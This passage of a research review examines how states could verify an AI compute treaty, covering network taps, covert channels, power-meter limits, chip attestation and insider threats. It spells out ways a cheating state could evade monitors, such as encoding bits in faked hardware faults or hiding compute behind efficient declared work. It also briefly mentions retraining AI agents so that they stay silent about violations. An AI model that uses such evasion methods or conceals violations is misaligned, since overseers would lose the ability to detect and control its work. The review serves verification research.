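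A could send a message by cutting an answer short at a chosen point and blaming a hardware fault. By the paper's estimate, a cluster of 200,000 chips would have about 96 genuine faults a day. If A controlled where each answer stopped, it could send about 1,250 bits a day without raising the fault rate.

Servers can send messages without using the network cable, through radio waves, sound, heat or small changes in the power they draw. Cankaya proposes shielding, power-line filters and jammers, and considers it much more realistic to keep such leaks below a few thousand bits a second than to eliminate them. Secure government rooms are already designed to leak almost nothing, but their power filters are mostly handmade specialist products. A treaty would need large numbers of cheaper ones.

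At 1,000 bits a second, A couldn't get a whole model out in any useful time, but it could run the model inside and ask it questions with short, valuable answers. A password for a rival's military network would take less than a second to send. B therefore also needs to know whether the chips did any undeclared work, even if hardly any data came out.

The guarded room needs stricter protection than the rest of the data centre, because B's programmable computers handle A's secrets there and even a few leaked bits could matter. The room could be as small as three server racks, which would make it easier to protect.

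### What about traffic between the chips?

B could look for secret work by tapping the links inside the cluster, but these carry far more data than leaves the building. If each of the 30,000 chips used one 400-gigabit-per-second link at full speed, they would send 1.5 petabytes every second, more than the earlier estimate for a whole day of outgoing answers. B would therefore have to record a random sample. Keeping one part in 100,000 would reduce the total to about 1.3 petabytes a day.

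This matters most for training, where thousands of chips constantly exchange results. Cankaya suggests either putting the entire training cluster inside one perimeter or sampling the internal links. The sampled data would be long lists of numbers, so B would need A's records to work out which calculation the numbers came from.

Splitting the light also weakens the signal. Each side loses about 3 decibels, or half the light, in an equal split, and connectors add to the loss. Corning, which makes fibre-optic equipment, has tested passive taps on 400-gigabit links. It warns that one common type of connection could add 0.25 decibels and another 0.6. Amodo Design, an engineering company, is studying whether splitters work reliably at the higher signalling speeds inside AI clusters. Optical splitters can't tap the copper connections that link some chips at short range. According to Baker and colleagues,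 tapping all communication between chips would require changes to proprietary parts that manufacturers sometimes package with the chips.

Encryption is another obstacle. Nvidia's newest racks encrypt the links between chips, which makes them harder for A to tap but also means B's tap would record unreadable data. A could store the keys and supply them when B chose a sample, but it might be reluctant because leaked keys could expose its model.

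### Can power meters find secret work?

A power meter needs no access to A's data, and A can't change the meter's reading by rewriting a chip's software. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, tested how much a meter helps against a state trying to hide something. They assumed a perfect meter and measured Nvidia A100 chips.

A controls much of what determines the energy per operation, including the chip's voltage, so it can run its declared work efficiently and use the saved energy for secret work. The total energy use then looks the same as that of an honest but less efficient run.

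Kimpson and colleagues express the result as a share of all the operations that the machine could perform at full speed in the declared number format:

| What B knows | Hidden work that B can't rule out |
|---|---|
| Power use only, worst case | 116 per cent |
| Power use only, with a specific cheating schedule | At least 41 per cent |
| Power use, plus a re-run of the declared work under matching conditions and the tightest other restrictions | 5.9 per cent |

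The first figure is above 100 per cent because the hidden work could use a simpler number format, which the chip processes faster. It is also a cautious estimate, because it combines the best conditions for the cheat even if no real schedule could achieve them all at once.

If the same percentages applied to the 30,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, 41 per cent would be about 3.9 × 10^26 operations a year, nearly four times the treaty limit. With the strictest checks, the hidden total would be about 5.6 × 10^25 a year, so A would need almost two years to reach the limit. These conversions are rough, because newer chips may behave differently and simpler number formats may be less useful for training. But Kimpson and colleagues show that a more accurate meter wouldn't solve B's problem.

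Their strictest result also depends on knowing that the declared work took place. B needs the fingerprints and re-runs to confirm this, so the power meter is not a fully independent layer of verification.

### Which parts have people tested?

Many of the components already exist. Deutsche Börse, the German stock exchange company, used 60 devices in Frankfurt to copy and time-stamp trading traffic, and about 100 American service providers use one company's probe for legal interception. These systems show that taps can work reliably on busy networks. They are weaker evidence that taps can resist tampering, because the building's owner normally wants them to work.

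The parts specific to a treaty are less advanced:

| Part | Built or tested | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Passive splitters | Maker's tests on 400-gigabit links | Reliable use on the fastest links inside AI clusters |
| Active warden | A reprogrammed network switch that handled 100-gigabit traffic | A version with fixed circuits that is harder to attack |
| Complete fingerprinting gateway | A software simulation at about 39 megabits per second | A hardware device |
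| Exact re-runs | A working emulator for one small language model | Enough speed for routine checks |
| Power accounting | Measurements on A100 chips | Tests on newer chips and whole data centres |
| Memory wiping | Early experiments by Amodo Design | A method that works reliably against a cheating owner |

The gateway simulation was about 2,500 times slower than a 100-gigabit link. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* argues that existing hardware could close the gap, and estimates that a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months. The demonstration would need only one AI server, one gateway and one verification server. The paper also calls for specialists in computer and physical security to attack the finished design. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* likewise includes a plan for a prototype but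 no test results.

According to Lawfare, a pilot of a related idea by the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic showed that they could jointly inspect code and then run it on private data from more than one of them. This is evidence that organisations can agree on what a confidential test should reveal. But the pilot relied on hardware designed to keep computations secret, so it didn't show how rivals could run such tests without trusting the same chips.

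Researchers have begun to agree on what to build next. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* reports on a Berkeley workshop of about 40 people from companies, think tanks, universities and nonprofits. They mostly agreed on a first version with monitoring devices added to existing data centres and a verification cluster that can release very little information. Participants with technical backgrounds also became more interested in small demonstrations using ordinary components. The agreement is a reason to fund this approach, though people who attend such a workshop are likely to favour it already.

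None of these projects has tested a complete guarded data centre against a team trying to cheat. Cankaya's target of installation within weeks or months could apply only after engineers have finished the design, tested it and arranged production. Some basic questions remain open, such as how to install the taps securely and power them.

### What could the chips record that outside monitors can't?

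Security features inside an AI chip have direct access to its code and data. A trustworthy chip could record that it trained a particular model, even if no result left the server. Ansari lists other facts it might certify, including that a safety test took place, that training didn't use a prohibited dataset, and that total computing stayed below a limit. Outside monitors have to infer these facts from traffic, power use and repeated calculations.

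Baker and colleagues therefore expect on-chip checks to eventually leave the smallest margin of error. They think off-chip checks are best suited to situations where a small amount of undeclared computing isn't a serious danger. Such an amount may be safe early in a treaty but not later. If algorithms continue to become six times more efficient each year, the 5.6 × 10^25 operations that A might hide from the strictest power checks would achieve as much a year later as about 3.4 × 10^26 operations do today.

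With on-chip checks, the same chip runs A's work and reports on it. If the reporting has a permanent flaw, someone has to replace the whole chip, whereas B can replace a faulty external monitor and leave the AI chips in place. Ansari rates attestation on AI chips as still needing research before governments can rely on it.

States could start with external monitors and add on-chip checks as better chips became available. The guarded room would make some attacks on those chips harder. For example, someone using the TEE.fail method would have to open a server in front of cameras. The room would offer less protection against a software attack that doesn't require opening the server, so B would still need to compare the chip's records with the fingerprints from its taps. A would then have to falsify both sets of evidence so that they matched, including for traffic it had committed to before it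 knew which records B would check.

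## What if insiders help the cheating state?

Guards can watch State A's servers day and night for State B, but A may be able to bribe or threaten a guard. The same applies to several other people whose honesty B relies on:

| Insider | How the insider could help A | What B could no longer assume | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre worker | Lay a cable around a network tap | The monitors cover all the equipment | Surprise inspections and private interviews |
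| Chip designer | Put a backdoor in a monitor or its firmware | An intact monitor reports honestly | Several sign-offs for each change; checks of finished chips |
| Holder of a signing key | Sign a licence for forbidden work | A valid signature means that B approved | Divided keys |
| Guard | Look away while A opens a monitor | Nobody has touched the equipment | Mixed-nationality pairs and rotation |
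| Inspector | Ignore a broken seal, or tell A which servers B will check | Inspections find tampering, and A can't predict them | Random pairing and repeat checks by another team |

The data-centre workers need no bribe, because they already work for A. The others may be loyal to B until A approaches them.

A designer would find it hard to act alone. An interviewee with manufacturing experience told Baker and colleagues that many people in a chip company would normally know about a change to an existing chip's mask, the pattern for its circuits. Several people have to sign off, software enforces those approvals, and engineers test the chips for anomalies. If the whole company is helping A, the approvals won't stop the change, but everyone who signs becomes a possible witness.

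### Dividing a key

If one official holds the key that licenses A's chips, A only has to corrupt that official. B can divide the key among five officials so that any three can use it. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to do this in 1979. In the simplest version, the key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each official knows one point on the line. Any two officials can work out the line and find the key, but one official's point is compatible with every possible key. To require three officials, B replaces the line with a curve that takes three points to determine.

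Suppose each official has a 2 per cent chance of helping A, independently of the others. If one official held the key, A would have a one in 50 chance of getting it. If the key were split into shares among five officials, with any three shares enough to reconstruct it, A's chance would fall to about one in 13,000. But three officials who refused to cooperate could stop B from issuing any licences, and splitting the key gives no protection if a corrupt administrator created all five shares. The computer that combines the shares is another weak point. Some signature methods avoid this by letting each official produce part of a signature, so that nobody assembles the key.

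### Pairs and rotation

Under paired access, nobody may enter a sensitive room or open a monitor alone. Armed forces use a similar two-person rule for nuclear weapons. A pair with one person from each state protects both sides, since A's representative can watch for spying while B's watches for tampering. B also needs a second person on its side, because A's representative won't report A's cheating. If that person comes from a third country, A has to pressure people with different employers and families in different places.

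Rotating inspectors makes it harder for A to know whom to bribe. If B has 40 inspectors and A has corrupted four, both members of a randomly chosen pair will be corrupt only about once in 130 visits. If the pair were fixed, A would need to bribe only two inspectors. But inspectors who keep moving may not know a building well enough to notice a new cable.

Recruiting insiders is also dangerous for A. If each inspector has a 20 per cent chance of reporting an approach, approaching four gives B a 59 per cent chance of hearing about at least one attempt.

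*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's draft treaty, would have both the inspected state and the state requesting an inspection approve the inspectors. This would let the inspected state keep out suspected spies, but it could also reject the most experienced inspectors or approve those it expects to be able to bribe.

### The cheat's own staff

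A forbidden training run has insiders too. Baker and colleagues counted 287 contributors in OpenAI's paper on GPT-4, 529 in Meta's on Llama 3 and 1,254 in Google DeepMind's on Gemini. These lists probably leave out many people who build and maintain data centres. Three of the six verification layers that Baker and colleagues propose depend on such people:

- **Whistleblower programmes** help employees who want to report a violation.
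- **Interviews** may expose a violation that employees are trying to hide, for example because their stories don't match.
- **National intelligence** uses spies, intercepted communications and hacking, and can work without A's cooperation.

Who would know depends on the violation. If A lies about a declared training run, the researchers on that run may notice. A hidden cluster would also involve builders, security staff, chip and energy suppliers, and people in finance and procurement. To defeat the chips' security, A would probably need hardware security specialists, who are scarce. One academic estimated that the United States has 100 to 200, including graduate students, and another estimated that Europe has at least 200. Baker and colleagues suggest that B might be able to identify most of the leading specialists and give them a chance to report, though this would miss any whom A has trained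 in secret.

MIRI's draft estimates that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff in total, of whom probably only hundreds are critical to the most advanced work. Interviewing all 5,000 twice a year would take only about a dozen full-time interviewers, each doing four interviews a day.

### How would a protected visit work?

Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, class whistleblowing as something a state can encourage without the other state's permission. They acknowledge that a determined cheat could physically or digitally stop employees from contacting the verifier. Encrypted messages don't solve this if A has cameras in the employee's home or has tampered with their phone. Baker and colleagues therefore propose regular visits in person:

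1. A periodically sends its relevant employees to a nearby building that B has secured. Because everyone goes, a visit doesn't identify a whistleblower.
2. B checks that they are the right people, using publications, social media and questions that someone in that job should be able to answer. An impostor could also report the deception.
3. Each employee reads A's declarations about their own work on a computer that A provides. A representative of each state supervises, but neither can see the screen. B takes only a cryptographic fingerprint of the files, to confirm that A gave B the same declarations.
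4. The employee tells B in private whether anything is false, within limits that A and B have agreed.
5. All visits last equally long, so that A can't tell who had more to say.

The third step matters because an employee may know what a cluster was doing without knowing what A told B about it. The fourth step protects A's secrets. Employees could describe a suspected violation but couldn't hand over models, data or code. A could also ask them afterwards whether B had pressed them for more.

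Sending every employee would be impractical at the largest suppliers. TSMC and Amazon's cloud business each have around 100,000 employees, so Baker and colleagues would invite mainly the most relevant ones. A cheating state could respond by giving sensitive jobs to people who aren't invited.

MIRI's draft is weaker on this point. It allows the researcher's own government to oversee interviews to prevent misconduct, and few people would accuse their government while one of its officials is in the room.

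### Money and asylum

American financial regulators already pay whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties that result from their information. Wasil and colleagues describe a case in which three people revealed that the bank Merrill Lynch had misused customers' money. The bank paid $415 million to settle, and the whistleblowers received $83 million. B could pay $83 million for news of a secret cluster of 30,000 chips, which is less than a tenth of what the chips cost.

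Large rewards also attract liars. Before the 2003 Iraq war, American officials relied on an Iraqi informant, code-named Curveball, who had invented a story about mobile biological weapons laboratories while seeking asylum in Germany. Baker and colleagues suggest paying only when other evidence confirms a report.

Money would be little use to A's employees if they were imprisoned for reporting their government, which controls the police and the border. MIRI's draft would protect whistleblowers, their relatives and their close associates. It would cancel any confidentiality agreement that forbids a report, and treat both retaliation and leaking a whistleblower's name as violations of the treaty. Other countries would offer asylum, travel documents and help with the journey.

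These promises are least reliable when insiders most need them, because a state that is already breaking the treaty may break this part too. Anonymity protects insiders better, but B can reveal who they are by acting on a report. If only five people knew about the hidden cluster, A will question all five as soon as inspectors arrive. B could first look for satellite or financial evidence that would explain the inspection, though this would use up some of the time before the run ends.

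A report also helps only if inspectors can act on it. Under MIRI's draft, the site's host must admit inspectors within 24 hours of a request, and officials may search people and vehicles leaving in the meantime. But the request needs a consensus of the Executive Council, so if A is the United States or China, it could apparently block an inspection of its own site.

### What are the chances that somebody talks?

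If each of 100 participants independently has a 1 per cent chance of reporting the violation, the chance of at least one report is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent. With 287 participants, the number of contributors to GPT-4, it would be 94 per cent.

However, participants' decisions are unlikely to be independent. A will choose people it considers loyal, and all of them will fear the same security service. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that A has chosen so well that nobody will report, and a 10 per cent chance that it has chosen badly, in which case each person has a 10 per cent chance of reporting. Each person's overall chance of reporting is still 1 per cent, but the chance of at least one report falls from 63 per cent to about 10 per cent. Adding more participants would hardly raise it.

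Secrecy also reduces the number of witnesses. If only 20 of the 100 know enough to recognise a violation, the chance that at least one reports it is 18 per cent, even when they decide independently. Wasil and colleagues list secrecy and a small organisation as the obvious ways to evade a whistleblower programme. Baker and colleagues doubt that rewards and private visits would overcome a major effort by A to keep its staff loyal and tell each of them as little as possible.

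### Fourteen years of silence

The Soviet biological weapons programme is a discouraging case for anyone relying on insiders to expose cheating. The Soviet Union co-sponsored the treaty banning such weapons, which took effect in 1975, but secretly expanded its programme using a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The United States suspected a violation, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and outsiders could not settle the question. No senior scientist defected until 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik reached Britain. President Yeltsin of Russia acknowledged the programme in 1992.

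Even if only 10,000 people had worked on the Soviet biological weapons programme, they would have accumulated 140,000 person-years of work before Pasechnik defected. If one defection per 140,000 person-years were typical, a secret AI project with 500 people would have less than a 0.1 per cent chance of producing one during a 96-day run. The chance would probably be higher under a treaty like A and B's, because Soviet scientists could rarely travel and the biological weapons treaty had no inspectors for them to talk to. Still, the Soviet case suggests that a large workforce does little to expose cheating if workers have no safe way to report it.

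The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, had a different outcome. It broke no treaty, but a rival wanted to discover it, and Soviet agents and sympathisers penetrated it, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage*. This happened even though the project had extensive security. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* reports that it employed nearly 129,000 people at its peak, and that the FBI checked the background of each one. American counterintelligence agents worked under cover, including one who spent over two years as a hotel clerk. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov found another clue in 1942, when he noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. MIRI's draft would use a similar clue by tracking where AI researchers work, since a secret project might have to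 pull many of them from their usual jobs.

These two cases suggest that active spying may work faster than waiting for a volunteer. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA has often learned of nuclear violations from national intelligence agencies, but they don't want an international body to do its own spying, because that would expose every member to a new risk. Countries with weak intelligence services could instead rely on the United States and China to watch each other.

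B can't get a reliable success rate from history, because nobody can count the secret programmes that were never discovered. The easiest violations may also need few people. According to the US National Academies, the most straightforward way to keep an illegal nuclear arsenal is to move existing weapons to a secret site and falsely declare that they never existed or were dismantled long ago. A could similarly hide chips before its first declaration, which would involve fewer people than building a secret chip factory.

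### What if AI agents replace the witnesses?

Automation would reduce the number of potential witnesses for all three personnel-based layers. If AI agents reduced the 100 participants to ten, the chance of a report would fall from 63 to about 10 per cent, even if people still decided independently whether to report. Baker and colleagues suggest that some people could remain, including leaders, the staff who build and maintain data centres, and anyone overseeing the AI. But leaders are likely to be the most committed to the violation, and maintenance workers may not know what the chips are computing.

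A treaty could require AI agents to report violations and refuse to help with them. A might remove this behaviour, but Baker and colleagues point out that the people who removed it would be potential whistleblowers themselves. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that a few years of research could probably make AI systems of that time refuse to violate international agreements, but that this might be extremely difficult with more capable ones. Copies of one model also wouldn't be independent witnesses, because if A retrained the model successfully, every copy would stay silent.

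*Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in a CIA journal, argues that AI will make technical intelligence cheap but flood the world with disinformation, and may make electronic communications less secure. It concludes that human sources will become more important. But it also says security services may use AI to predict where foreign intelligence officers will operate, which would make those sources harder to meet.

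Better lie detectors could make a small number of witnesses more useful. *Plan A*, a proposal for slowing AI development, recommends speeding up research on them while acknowledging their downsides. Baker and colleagues decline to recommend this because of the potential for abuse. A government with reliable lie detectors could also use them to find whistleblowers before they reached B.

### Which proposals plan for insiders?

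Baker and colleagues give the most detailed account of A's own staff, including who would know about each violation and how they could report it. MIRI's draft goes further on legal protection and asylum. Wasil and colleagues more briefly outline incentives and ways to evade them. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblowing and interviews to be effective.

The proposals pay much less attention to people who betray B. RAND and Cankaya both name corrupt insiders as a threat, and Cankaya suggests teams whose members come from diverse backgrounds and watch one another. None of the proposals estimates how many guards or inspectors A could corrupt, or how often B would have to rotate them. B would need those estimates to judge how secure a guarded data centre is, because a few bribes may cost A far less than breaking a sealed chip.
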